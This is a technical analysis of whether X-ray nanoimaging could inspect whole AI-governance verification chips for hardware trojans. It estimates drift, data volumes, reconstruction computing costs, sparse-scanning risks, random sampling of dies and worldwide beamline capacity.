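The longer a scan runs, the more the instrument drifts. In Innovations Report's *A New X-Ray Microscope for Nanoscale Imaging*, the Brookhaven physicist Evgeny Nazaretski described an earlier microscope's drift of two nanometres per hour as a new benchmark. A steady drift at that rate would reach 20 nanometres, die A's resolution, after 10 hours and would exceed 2 micrometres after 1,100 hours. The instrument therefore has to keep measuring the chip's position and correcting for drift. According to Gao, interferometers in the newer Brookhaven system track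 a precision disc on the sample stage in three dimensions as it scans and rotates.

The interferometers track the disc, so they miss some movements of the chip itself. The chip can creep in its mount, and warming a centimetre of silicon by one degree lengthens it by about 26 nanometres. Software has to detect these movements. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* notes that the algorithm the Swiss group wrote for its wobbling beam could also correct for a less stable microscope, given enough computing power.

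If the fine stage reaches only 100 micrometres, as the Swiss one does, software also has to join 10,000 patches. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* cites projects that stitched together images of whole mouse brains at a resolution of 1 micrometre, but Die A needs joins 50 times finer. Errors also accumulate, so if each join is off by 5 nanometres in a random direction, the patches at opposite edges of the die end up about 50 nanometres out of place relative to each other.

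An inspector with the chip's design file can tolerate that, because each patch can be aligned with the layout separately. Gaps are more serious, since an unscanned strip a micrometre wide can hide a swapped logic cell. An overlap of 5 micrometres between neighbouring patches would guard against gaps and add about 11 per cent to the scan.

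## Data volume and reconstruction computing

At the Swiss spacing, scanning die A produces 40 billion frames. Each frame in Kang and colleagues' data set is 512 by 512 pixels. At 2 bytes per pixel, a frame takes up half a megabyte and the full scan takes up 21 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That would fill about 700 hard disks of 30 terabytes each.

Those frames yield 27-nanometre voxels, which are slightly too coarse for die A. To get 13-nanometre voxels, each frame must be about twice as wide and hold four times as many pixels. At that size, the finer Swiss scan's 50 billion frames total about 105 petabytes. The finished image is much smaller, at 1.4 petabytes. It has 3.5 × 10¹⁴ voxels in about 600 layers, and each voxel takes up 4 bytes.

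Denser scans produce far more data. Babu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning at the edge enables real-time streaming ptychographic imaging*, calculate that one flat scan of a square millimetre in 100-nanometre steps, with a million-pixel detector, yields 200 terabytes. Scanning a square centimetre the same way, with 2,000 projections, would yield 40 exabytes, almost 2,000 times the 21 petabytes.

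The table shows how fast the data would arrive for several scan times.

| Scan time for die A (1 cm²) | 27 nm voxels (21 PB) | 13 nm voxels (105 PB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 gigabits per second | 27 gigabits per second |
| 400 hours | 120 gigabits per second | 580 gigabits per second |
| 100 hours | 470 gigabits per second | 2.3 terabits per second |
| 10 hours | 4.7 terabits per second | 23 terabits per second |
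| 1 hour | 47 terabits per second | 230 terabits per second |

Argonne National Laboratory's *Reducing and Moving Light Source Data Intelligently* describes a dedicated terabit link between the Advanced Photon Source and the laboratory's supercomputers. At a terabit per second, the link would take about two days to carry the smaller data set and ten days to carry the larger one. It could keep up with a 400-hour scan but not a 10-hour one. In *Argonne's upgraded X-ray source being linked with nation's top supercomputers*, Harmon (2026) expects the Advanced Photon Source to produce up to 100 times more data over the next decade.

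Storing one die's frames is feasible. They would fill about a tenth of the disk space at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has had more than 1,000 petabytes since 2023. But the frames from a thousand dies would need about a hundred times CERN's capacity, so inspectors working at that scale would have to delete most frames once they had each die's image. If two states later disagreed about what an image showed, they could no longer go back to the raw data.

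### Compressing the frames

Most of the bytes in a frame carry little information. At the minimum exposure for a thinned die, about 225,000 photons per frame pass through the chip onto 262,144 pixels. Most of the photons hit the bright central disc, so many of the outer pixels record nothing. *Strategies for on-chip digital data compression for X-ray pixel detectors* (Miceli, 2020) describes a simple circuit at the edge of the detector chip that avoids sending the zeros. On ptychography data, it compressed the frames more than sevenfold on average, which would reduce 105 petabytes to 15.

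Stronger compression discards information. *A 28nm Multiply-Accumulate ASIC Architecture for On-Chip Data Compression* (2025) presents a circuit design for a detector of 192 by 168 pixels. The circuit multiplies each frame by a matrix and sends out only the result, a list of numbers 100 to 250 times smaller than the frame. At a million frames per second, hundredfold compression would reduce the detector's output from about 390 gigabits per second to less than 4. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *New chip technology enables real-time insights from scientific data*, the team is still working to get the chip from design to fabrication.

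One way to choose the matrix is principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of example frames. This is risky for inspection because a rare change to the circuit may scatter light in a way that none of the examples show, and the compression would then remove part of the evidence of that change.

The number of resolution elements also sets a hard limit on compression. Die A has 10¹⁴ of them, so 21 petabytes come to about 1,700 bits for each. Compressing the frames more than 1,700-fold would leave less than one bit per element, too little to record whether each one contains metal unless the software assumes something about the layout. AlphaGalileo's *Real-time compression of scientific data with over 8,000-time reduction* reports a ratio well above that limit. Such a ratio may suit other experiments, but not the inspection of an unknown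 chip.

### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval, the first computing step, turns the frames of each projection into a picture and takes by far the most computation. In each round, the software performs at least two Fourier transforms per frame, one from the chip to the detector and one back. The work is therefore roughly proportional to the total number of pixels in all the frames times the number of rounds. Halving the voxel size quadruples the pixels in each projection and doubles the number of projections needed, so the work grows about eightfold.

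In the Swiss data set, 1,000 rounds for all 2,000 projections took 4.05 hours on ten GTX 1080 graphics processors, a gaming model from 2016. That is about 40 processor-hours for a thousandth of a square millimetre, or 4 million processor-hours per square centimetre. The published timings are for a small reconstructed block, but the procedure retrieves whole projections, so the 4.05 hours probably cover the full field of view.

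At 13-nanometre voxels, one projection of die A has about 590 billion pixels and takes up almost 5 terabytes. This is far more than one graphics processor can hold, so the software has to cut each projection into patches. With patches 100 micrometres wide, the work for die A is split into more than 20 million jobs of about 2,000 frames each, and each job fits on one processor.

Phase retrieval seems to divide among processors more efficiently when the amount of data grows with the number of processors. Du, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Pty-Chi*, split one small data set of 6,732 frames among several Nvidia H100 processors. Two processors cut the time by only 22 per cent, and four brought almost no further gain, because the processors spent too much time exchanging updates. Dong, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *High-Performance Multi-Mode Ptychography Reconstruction on Distributed GPUs*,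 found that the time stayed nearly constant when they added processors and data together. Die A resembles the second case, since it has far more patches than any computer has processors.

### Alignment and inversion

Next, the software has to align the projections. Phase retrieval leaves an unknown constant and an unknown slope in each patch's phase, which the software removes by matching the overlaps between neighbouring patches. The recorded positions are also slightly wrong. To correct them, the software computes what each projection should look like from a draft of the three-dimensional image, shifts the measured projection to fit, and repeats. Alignment can't be split into fully independent jobs, because a correction to one patch affects its neighbours and every other angle. However, the processors only need to exchange a few numbers per patch.

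Inversion then combines the projections into a volume. Each voxel collects a contribution from every projection. Halving the voxel size makes the work 16 times larger, because there are eight times as many voxels and twice as many projections are needed. In laminography, this work is easy to split among processors because a ray at a tilt of 61 degrees moves only about 14 micrometres sideways between the top and bottom of the wiring. Each processor can therefore build one block of the die using data from that block and a narrow margin around it.

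These two steps take much less time than phase retrieval. In the Argonne scan described by Kang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, alignment and upsampling took about 5 hours and inversion took 1, compared with 362 for phase retrieval. In the Swiss data set, the two steps took 0.218 hours on one processor. They would need about 22,000 processor-hours per square centimetre if that figure covers the full field, or over a million if it covers only the small block.

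### Chips deeper than the focus

Phase retrieval can treat the chip as flat only within the depth of focus. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* puts this depth at 650 micrometres for a resolution of 100 nanometres and 6.5 micrometres for 10 nanometres, using 15 keV photons. Scaled to die A's resolution of 20 nanometres and photon energy of 6.2 keV, the depth of focus is about 11 micrometres, less than the 16.5 micrometres of wiring that the tilted beam travels through. The Swiss group reached 19 nanometres in the same geometry, so the limit isn't sharp. At 10 nanometres and the same photon energy, the depth of focus would be less than 3 micrometres.

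The remedy is to model the chip as a stack of thin slices and calculate how the wave spreads from one to the next. Each slice needs its own Fourier transforms, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of slices. But the slices also provide some depth information, and *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* calculates that the number of angles can fall in the same proportion, which in theory cancels out the extra work. The DESY group used a more accurate method that fits all the frames to one three-dimensional model, but it requires the processors to exchange much more data.

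### What the computing costs

Processors have become much faster since these measurements. For electron ptychography, *PtyRAD* (2025) found that reconstruction speed rises almost exactly in proportion to a graphics processor's memory bandwidth. An Nvidia Grace Hopper chip has about 12 times the bandwidth of a GTX 1080 and more than four times that of the V100 processors used for the Argonne scan.

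Argonne recently expanded its shared computing service with a system called Tara. It contains 2,688 Grace Hopper chips, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026). The table shows three published phase-retrieval times extrapolated to a square centimetre at voxels of 27 or 28 nanometres, then scaled by bandwidth to estimate times on Tara. The HEPS row assumes 1,000 rounds at 1.7 seconds each, the time that *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography* reports for 841 large frames.

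| Reconstruction | Original hardware | Processor-hours per cm² | Hours per cm² on all of Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss laminography | 10 GTX 1080 | 4 million | 120 (5 days) |
| HEPS test chart | 1 RTX 5090 | 6 million | 1,000 (6 weeks) |
| Argonne tomography | 8 V100 | 124 million | 10,400 (14 months) |

The Argonne scan needs the most computing, mainly because it recorded over 20 times as many frames per unit of area as the Swiss one. The Argonne and HEPS reconstructions also model the beam as a mixture of coherent parts, and each part needs its own Fourier transforms. A whole-die scanner that used a wide band of wavelengths or a continuously moving stage would need similar modelling, so the Swiss figure probably underestimates the computing it would require.

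Using 13-nanometre voxels multiplies the Swiss figure by five. Die A would then take about 1.6 million Grace Hopper chip-hours, or 600 hours on all of Tara. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5 million. Even at 27 nanometres, Die B would take about 13,000 chip-hours and cost under $40,000.

Computing mainly adds cost as long as the scan is slow. The inspectors would need about 4,000 Grace Hopper chips running continuously to keep up with a 400-hour scan of die A, and about 16,000 for a 100-hour scan. A 10-hour scan would need 160,000, as many as some of the largest AI data centres contain. If a beamline ever reaches that speed, computing could well limit how many dies it can check, unless the software becomes much more efficient.

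The inspectors also have to trust the computers that reconstruct the image. A state that suspects a chip's maker would be relying on thousands of processors that nobody has inspected. Since each patch can be reconstructed independently, each state could copy the frames, reconstruct a random selection of patches on its own hardware and compare the results.

### Live reconstruction

Much faster reconstruction already exists, though for a different purpose. Babu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each frame directly into a small piece of the image, without repeated rounds. It kept up with a detector running at 2,000 frames per second when the frames were 128 by 128 pixels, but processed only 100 per second at 512 by 512 pixels. The training data were conventional reconstructions from the same experiment, so the network's accuracy depends on theirs.

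US laboratories are now developing this approach together in a project called SYNAPS-I. According to Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026), the project covers seven X-ray and neutron facilities and will add machine learning to existing methods for ptychography and for labelling the parts of an image. ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National Labs* reports that, in a test at Argonne on microelectronics and quantum samples, SYNAPS-I analysed 1.3 terabytes of data in real time on a single graphics processor. A comparable experiment without AI would have taken about 2,500 processor-hours. At that rate, 21 petabytes would take 40 million processor-hours, which is between the Swiss and Argonne figures.

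If the AI speedup carried over fully, computing would take almost no time compared with the scan. But the Argonne team sent the saved data to a supercomputer for refinement. *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025) likewise proposes its networks for steering experiments, where speed matters more than image quality.

The demonstrations so far fit that role. At Argonne, an AI agent used live images to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes an automated experiment that surveyed a large area and chose the interesting parts for high-resolution scans. An inspector could instead use live images to check data quality. If the beam drifted or the stage left a gap, the operators could rescan that patch while the die was still in the instrument. The slower conventional reconstruction could run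 afterwards.

### Comparing the image with the design

The last step is comparing the finished image with the design file. Software labels each voxel as metal or insulator, aligns each patch with the layout and lists the differences. Even if labelling took 100,000 operations per voxel, a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish die A in about 100 hours. Reading the 1.4 petabytes from storage at 100 gigabytes per second would take four hours. Berkeley Lab says that labelling scientific images automatically is still a significant challenge, but the difficulty is accuracy rather than computing power.

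Rechecking errors could take more computing than the comparison itself. If the software misread one resolution element in a billion, it would report 100,000 false differences on die A. Reconstructing a 10-micrometre-wide patch around each one again would take about 160,000 Grace Hopper hours, a tenth of the original job. At one error in a hundred million, the rechecks would take as much computing time as the first reconstruction.

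## Whether fewer measurements can still reveal a hidden change

A scan needs more photons, frames and computing the more of the die it measures, so measuring less is one way to speed it up. Published methods for doing this have cut the total time for small regions by factors of roughly 10 to 100. But they were designed to produce a good picture of an ordinary chip, and an inspector is looking for a change that someone has tried to disguise.

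### Zooming in on chosen regions

The Swiss microscope can switch from a coarse scan to a fine one without any change to its setup. Its 60-hour fine scan in 2019 covered 1.4 per cent of the area of its 30-hour overview. Scanning the whole overview area at the fine scan's rate would have taken about 4,300 hours, almost 50 times as long as the two scans took together.

Zooming in works when the coarse image shows where to look next. In the brain maps that *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* discusses, cell bodies are visible at a resolution of about a micrometre. Only the synapses, the connections between nerve cells, need 20-nanometre resolution, and they take up less than a ten-thousandth of a mouse brain. A synapse can exist only where two nerve fibres pass close together, and a coarser image can show those places.

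A trojan made from a look-alike logic cell may leave no such hint, because the cell sits exactly where the original would have been. In the 16-nanometre-generation chip that Holler and colleagues imaged, even the long lines of the lowest metal layer repeat every 576 nanometres. Half of that period is 288 nanometres, which is too fine for the overview's 500-nanometre resolution.

A longer coarse exposure would not solve this. A 500-nanometre image element covers as much area as 625 elements of 20 nanometres, so removing a 20-nanometre cube of copper changes its average phase by 1/625 as much as it would change that of a 20-nanometre element. Because of the inverse-square rule for contrast, finding the missing cube in the coarse image would take 625 times as many photons per unit area as in the fine one.

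A coarse scan of the whole die could still rule out large additions, such as an extra block of logic several micrometres wide. To find anything much smaller, inspectors have to scan the right spot finely, and they can't locate that spot from the coarse image.

### Fewer viewing angles

Another option is to scan the whole area finely but from fewer directions. Kang and colleagues did this with the Argonne scan, using 29 of its 349 angles and narrowing the tilt range from 70 degrees on either side to 17 degrees.

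Their software first makes a rough three-dimensional draft using two rounds of phase retrieval, compared with 600 for the full reconstruction. The layers blur together in this draft because the calculation separates only five slices, which the software then stretches to fill 280. A neural network then sharpens the draft. It was trained on pairs of drafts and full reconstructions from other parts of the same chip, each covering a block less than 2 micrometres wide.

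On the Swiss data set, Kang and colleagues used a network that had not been trained on any other circuit. The network starts from random noise, and the software adjusts it until the chip it describes would produce the measured projections. This method reduced the number of angles from 2,000 to 125.

| | Argonne scan | Swiss scan |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing angles | 349 to 29 | 2,000 to 125 |
| Recording time | 12.5 hours to 1 hour | 11.1 hours to 0.69 (exposure only) |
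| Saving in recording time | 12-fold | 16-fold |
| Published saving in computing | 105-fold | 4.67-fold |
| Published saving overall | 108-fold | 9.57-fold |
| Extrapolated rate with fewer angles | 45,000 hours per cm² at about 28 nm (5 years) | 69,000 hours per cm² at 27 nm voxels (8 years) |

The Argonne factors cannot all describe the same settings, because an overall saving can't exceed both of its parts. The published timings support the factor of 108 and imply that computing became about 147 times faster. The Swiss computing gain may not carry over to large areas, because the time reported for the new method is for a small block only.

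Both groups made a full scan and then withheld most of the angles from the software, so nobody has yet run the shorter scans. The shorter Swiss scan would probably still collect enough photons. If the old beam put roughly 10⁹ photons per second on the chip, the full scan used about 380 times the minimum number of photons needed for 27-nanometre elements, and a sixteenth of that is still more than 20 times the minimum.

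A sparse scan lacks information about depth because it has fewer angles from which to tell which layer a feature belongs to. According to *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*, software can fill in unmeasured angles, but the projections themselves contain no more information than before. With too few angles, the image loses detail or accuracy.

### What the software puts in the gaps

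The Argonne network learned from normal wiring, so it tends to fill gaps with normal wiring. Kang and colleagues say it would need retraining for structures very different from those it learned, such as wires at 45 degrees. A swapped logic cell is harder to detect because it differs so little from the original. If the rough draft looks almost the same with either cell, the network may well produce the original cell both times.

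*Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* warns of a similar error in brain maps. One method learns a dictionary of textures from the sample and fills in areas with little data using the most likely combination of those textures. When two nerve fibres run close together without connecting, the sparse data can look the same as data from a real synapse, so the method may add connections that don't exist.

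The paper nevertheless describes this method as particularly useful for chips, because they contain so many near-identical structures. That may be right for imaging the chip as a whole, but a trojan can be a single copy that differs from the others, or one extra via between two wires that normally pass each other. Missing a real difference is worse for an inspector than seeing a false one, because it lets the trojan through, whereas a false difference only requires a second scan.

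The Swiss network has no learned idea of a normal circuit, but it still relies on assumptions. The software looks for the three-dimensional image x that minimises

½ Σ |H_n x − y_n|² + λ TV(x)

where H_n x is the projection that x would produce at angle n, and y_n is the measured projection, filtered to bring out fine detail. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring voxels, and λ sets how much it counts. The second term favours smooth areas with few edges. A tiny isolated feature has a lot of edge for its volume, so the software may smooth it away if the data support it only weakly. Kang and colleagues made λ a hundred times smaller in the layers with the finest wiring, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

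The published error scores can't show whether a trojan would still be visible with fewer measurements. Both groups measured error against their own full scans, and the Argonne group had no design file to check against. One score, the bit-error rate, is the share of voxels that the software mislabels as metal or insulator. Both groups left out layers that were ambiguous even in the full scan, though a trojan could be in one of those layers.

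Even a very good score is weak evidence that any single wire is correct. The Argonne test strip contains about 600 million voxels. A missing via 50 nanometres on a side takes up about 45 of them, so getting it wrong adds less than one ten-millionth to the error rate. A bit-error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 600,000 wrong voxels, and the score wouldn't show whether the via was among them. A more informative test would be to alter some circuits, scan them from a few angles and count how many of the alterations the software finds. Neither paper reports one.

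### Assumptions an attacker has to respect

Some assumptions are safer because the manufacturing process makes them true of every chip, including one with a trojan. Lithography builds a chip as a stack of flat layers, so a trojan made in the same factory must also consist of flat layers. Aidukas and colleagues plan to fit the measurement to this structure and to adjust the scan settings for each rotation angle. They expect this to make scans faster and reduce the radiation dose, but they don't say by how much.

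It is similarly safe to assume that each voxel contains one of a few known materials. Assuming that wires run only in two perpendicular directions is riskier. Most do, but a factory might be able to print a short diagonal link, and a scan that skipped the angles where diagonals show up best could miss it. Before using a shortcut, inspectors should therefore ask whether an attacker could have violated the assumption behind it.

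### Letting software steer the scan

In the Argonne trial, the AI agent (a program that chooses its own next steps towards a goal) decided where to scan while searching for the boundary between two chip regions. SecurityLab's *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the search. The researchers started the agent deep inside one region. It scanned a small patch, then used the image to choose which way to move next. When it reached the boundary, it switched to a finer scan by itself.

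This required images within seconds. A model called PtychoFM reconstructed them almost as fast as the instrument collected the data, and a model from Meta picked out the features. The agent could carry out low-risk operations on its own but had to ask a person when the risk was higher or it was unsure. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that Argonne did not compare the agent with an experienced operator or give a success rate, so we don't know how much time it saves.

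A boundary between two regions is a large feature, and the agent had information that it existed. Inspectors don't know whether a chip contains a trojan or what it would look like. A maker with a copy of the steering software could also test different trojans until it found one that the software missed.

Steering might still save time if a quick first pass picked out doubtful spots for a second look. But a first pass with few photons is noisy. If software flagged every element that differed from its expected value by three times the noise, it would flag about one clean element in 740. At the Swiss spacing, each beam position on die A accounts for about 5 million elements, counting depth, so each position would produce almost 7,000 false alarms and the inspectors would have to rescan everything. A second look makes more sense for changes that affect many neighbouring elements, because they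 stand out better from the noise.

### Testing against the design file

Inspectors of a verification chip may have its design file, which most users of these methods lack. If so, they only need to test whether the chip matches the file, rather than image an unknown object. Holler and colleagues suggested in 2020 that design files could reduce the number of projections.

One way to do this is to calculate from the file what each projection should look like and compare it with the measured one. An altered wire changes the projection at nearly every angle, so even a few projections contain evidence of it. The inspectors can notice something is wrong before they know which layer it is in, then scan that spot from more angles.

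If the software uses the design file to fill gaps in the image, the unmeasured parts will match the design automatically. Inspectors should use the file only to predict measurements, and should count a match as evidence only where they have measured.

This test needs far fewer angles than imaging, but for the smallest changes it needs about as many photons. The usual photon count assumes a comparison of two noisy brightness values. With a design file, one of the two values is calculated and has no noise, which halves the number of photons needed. But die A has 10¹⁴ elements, so an alarm set at five times the noise would go off about 29 million times by chance. Limiting this to one false alarm requires a threshold of about 7.7 times the noise, which multiplies the number of photons by 2.3. Together, the two effects raise the number of photons needed by about a fifth.

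Even then, noise would push about half of the one-element changes below the threshold. Larger changes are easier to detect because the signals from their elements add up. A rerouted wire that covers 20 elements needs only about a twentieth of the exposure, provided the software searches for changes of that shape.

According to Holler and colleagues, the metal on a finished chip can deviate considerably from the drawn shapes, although the connections must be the same. Comparing shapes directly with the drawing would therefore flag rounded corners and slightly wide wires all over the die. The software has to compare the connections instead, which takes a clearer image, or predict the shapes that the factory prints. Repetition in the chip could help, because inspectors could average thousands of copies of the same logic cell and flag any copy that differs from the average.

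In the 2020 test with a false pattern in the design file, the software could detect patterns of varying density and a complete absence of metal. But Holler and colleagues report no false-alarm rate and did not test look-alike cells. They also used a densely sampled scan, so the test doesn't show how well the comparison works with fewer angles.

Planting the error in the file also makes the test too easy for a network trained on normal circuits. Because the chip was normal, such a network would probably have reconstructed it correctly, and the fake pattern in the file would have stood out. With a real trojan, the file is normal and the chip is altered, so the same network might reconstruct the altered circuit as a normal one and hide the change. A fair test of sparse scanning has to use an altered chip, or at least simulated measurements of an altered chip.

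### Scanning only part of the die

Inspectors who don't trust any of these shortcuts could scan only part of the die at full quality. If they choose a fraction f of the area at random, and a trojan occupies one small spot, they miss it with probability 1 − f, so scanning 10 per cent of the die misses it nine times out of ten.

Even those odds hold only if the maker doesn't know in advance which regions the inspectors will scan. Otherwise, it can put the trojan elsewhere, and the scan will miss it. The inspectors should choose the regions at random after they receive the finished chip. To assure both states that the selection is fair, each can contribute a secret random number and reveal it only after both have committed to their numbers.

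The odds improve if a trojan needs changes in several places, because finding any one of them is enough. For k widely separated spots, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − f)^k

if the inspectors choose many small patches independently. Changes that are close enough to fit in one patch count as a single spot. The table uses the forecast of 400 hours per square centimetre at 20 nanometres, which assumes the full 10,000-fold gain in speed, and ignores the extra time for moving between patches.

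| Share of die A scanned finely | Forecast time | Chance of missing 1 spot | 10 spots | 50 spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 hours | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 40 hours | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 100 hours | 75% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 200 hours | 50% | 0.1% | negligible |
| 90% | 360 hours | 10% | negligible | negligible |

These figures assume that the software detects every altered spot in the scanned area. If it detects only a fraction p of them, fp replaces f in the formula. With half the die scanned and p at 80 per cent, the chance of missing a single spot rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

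The maker would presumably try to keep its changes few and close together, so the column for one spot is the safest to rely on. In that column, the chance of detecting a change grows only in proportion to scanning time. Scanning a different region of each of several dies would add coverage, but only if the maker had altered all of them.

Inspectors can improve on a random choice if some circuits matter more than others. Suppose the circuits that sign a verification chip's certificates take up 5 per cent of die A. The inspectors could always scan those circuits and add a random sample of similar size from the rest. This would take about 40 hours in total. The scan would always cover a change in the signing circuits, but would miss a single change elsewhere about 95 per cent of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the design, because a change far from the signing circuits could falsify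 the data before the chip signs them.

A coarse scan of the whole die could be added to the fine sample. Levi and Aeppli forecast that scanning a square centimetre at 250 nanometres would take just under 30 hours, so the coarse scan and a 10 per cent fine sample would take about 70 hours in total. The two scans together could rule out large additions, but they would still miss a single swapped cell about nine times out of ten. This compromise would be unnecessary for Die B, because a complete scan of it would take an hour or less, according to the forecast based on the Swiss fine scan.

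## Checking every verification chip or only a sample

A treaty could rely on a million verification chips. At 100 minutes each, scanning them all with one X-ray beam would take 190 years of continuous operation. Whether states could check every chip therefore depends on the number of chips as well as the speed of a scan.

### How many chips there might be

The designs proposed so far imply anything from thousands of verification chips to tens of millions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says the number of AI chips in the world's data centres is entering the range of millions to tens of millions. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. They think each AI chip might need its own sensor or network tap (a device that records the data going in and out), which would mean making and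 installing millions of devices. One per server rack might be enough if states accept larger errors.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting a guarantee processor with each AI chip. One of their options uses three processors from different manufacturers in every device, which would triple the number of chips to check. Harack and colleagues think it is more practical to monitor larger groups, such as pods of several hundred AI chips that work closely together.

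Ten million AI chips would need 10 million verification chips if each had its own, about 140,000 if each rack of 72 (the size of Nvidia's NVL72 system) shared one, and 20,000 if each pod of 500 shared one.

Exempting small data centres may not reduce these numbers much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an agreement that would locate every non-trivial cluster. The estimates below assume fleets of 10,000 and 1,000,000 verification chips, each the size of die A.

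None of these proposals appears to call for nanometre-scale images of every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing the factory, stripping and scanning a random sample of chips, or both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes setting aside one in a thousand devices for close testing and imaging only some of those.

Harack and colleagues doubt that checking finished chips can work for the most advanced designs. They write that nobody knows a non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in such a chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. The Swiss and Argonne scans imaged small regions of fairly advanced chips with X-rays, but the objection still holds for whole dies.

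### What the world's beamlines could handle

About ten synchrotrons have beamlines that can do ptychography with X-rays energetic enough for chips, usually one to three each, so a reasonable guess is twenty suitable beamlines worldwide. A large synchrotron typically delivers about 5,000 hours of beam a year to its users, with the rest of the year taken up by maintenance, repairs and machine tests. The twenty beamlines would therefore provide about 100,000 hours a year if every other experiment on them stopped.

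Beamline time in the table is given in beamline-years of 5,000 hours, and all the entries are forecasts. The times per die can also be read as hours per square centimetre. They are for imaging at 20 nanometres, except in the last row.

| Time per die | Basis | 10,000 dies | 1,000,000 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | Photon count | 3.3 | 330 |
| 160 minutes | Photon count plus an hour of mounting and alignment | 5.3 | 530 |
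| 44 hours | Detector running at a million frames per second | 88 | 8,800 |
| 400 hours | 2019 fine scan with a 10,000-fold gain | 800 | 80,000 |
| 477 hours | The same at the fine scan's own resolution of 19 nm | 950 | 95,000 |

At 100 minutes per die, the twenty beamlines could scan the smaller fleet in two months and the larger one in 17 years. At 400 hours per die, they would need 40 years to scan the smaller fleet.

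The hour allowed for mounting and alignment is an assumption. Robots at protein crystallography beamlines change samples in about a minute, but those samples don't have to hold still to within nanometres. A die has to reach a steady temperature, and the operators have to find its rotation axis. The hour matters only if scans become very fast, since it adds 60 per cent to a 100-minute scan and almost nothing to a 400-hour one.

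States could build more beamlines. Scanning a million dies in a year at 100 minutes each would require about 330 beamlines. A large synchrotron has room for roughly 50, so states would need seven new synchrotrons that did nothing else. At 400 hours per die, they would need 1,600 synchrotrons.

If scans are fast, computing limits the number of chips that can be checked more than beam time does. Reconstructing one die would cost roughly $5 million, so 10,000 dies would cost $50 billion and keep 1.8 million Grace Hopper chips running for a year. A million dies would cost $5 trillion.

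Whether full checking is affordable depends heavily on how many AI chips each verification chip monitors. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects states and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, reconstruction would have to become about 1,700 times cheaper to meet the 10 per cent limit if every H100 had its own verification chip, but only about three times cheaper if one verification chip monitored a pod of 500.

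### How large a sample has to be

Suppose the maker has altered a fraction f of the chips, and a scan recognises an altered chip with probability q. One randomly drawn chip then exposes the maker with probability fq. The chance that n chips all pass is (1 − fq)^n. To push that chance down to 5 per cent, the inspectors need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fq)

chips, rounded up. The table gives the sample sizes, and the beam time they would take if every altered chip that is scanned is recognised.

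| Share of chips altered | Sample if q = 100% | Sample if q = 50% | Beamline-years at 100 minutes per die | Beamline-years at 400 hours per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 0.1 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 1 | 240 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 60,000 | 10 | 2,400 |

Sampling makes the fast scan easily manageable, but the 400-hour scan remains a problem because 299 chips would occupy all twenty beamlines for more than a year. Reconstructing 299 dies would cost about $1.5 billion. That is 5 per cent of the price of a million AI chips at $30,000 each, which is within Cankaya's upper limit.

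The formula doesn't include the fleet's size, so a sample of 299 is as informative about 10 million chips as about 100,000, provided that the same share is altered. But a cheater usually needs the same number of altered chips whatever the fleet's size. A thousand altered chips are 0.1 per cent of a million but only 0.01 per cent of 10 million, so the larger fleet needs a sample ten times as big.

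A clean sample also leaves room for cheating. If 299 chips from a fleet of a million all pass, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that the maker altered fewer than 10,000 chips, but they have learned little about whether it altered 100.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly calculates that testing a random one in a thousand devices gives a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who submits 1,000 altered ones. (The footnote describes the formula as the probability that no altered device is sampled, but it gives the probability that at least one is.) The 63 per cent is the chance that at least one altered device undergoes some kind of testing. If inspectors imaged only a tenth of the tested devices, the chance of imaging an altered one would be below 10 per cent.

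Other kinds of chip inspection allow much larger samples. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses a formula of the same logarithmic form to work out how many AI chips to inspect for traces of a forbidden training run. In its example, monitoring 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. An inspector could do at least 1,000 a year, checking each chip's serial number, reading its logs and looking for tampering. At that rate, 232 inspectors would be enough, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Scanning the same number of dies would take 77 beamline-years at 100 minutes per die, or almost 19,000 beamline-years at 400 hours per die.

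Scanning only part of each die and sampling more dies would not help. If inspectors scan a random tenth of each die and the change sits in one small spot, q falls to about a tenth. At f = 1 per cent, they would need to scan about 3,000 dies at 40 hours each instead of 299 dies at 400 hours each. That takes about the same beam time, but they would have to mount ten times as many dies.

### Changes in the masks and changes to single chips

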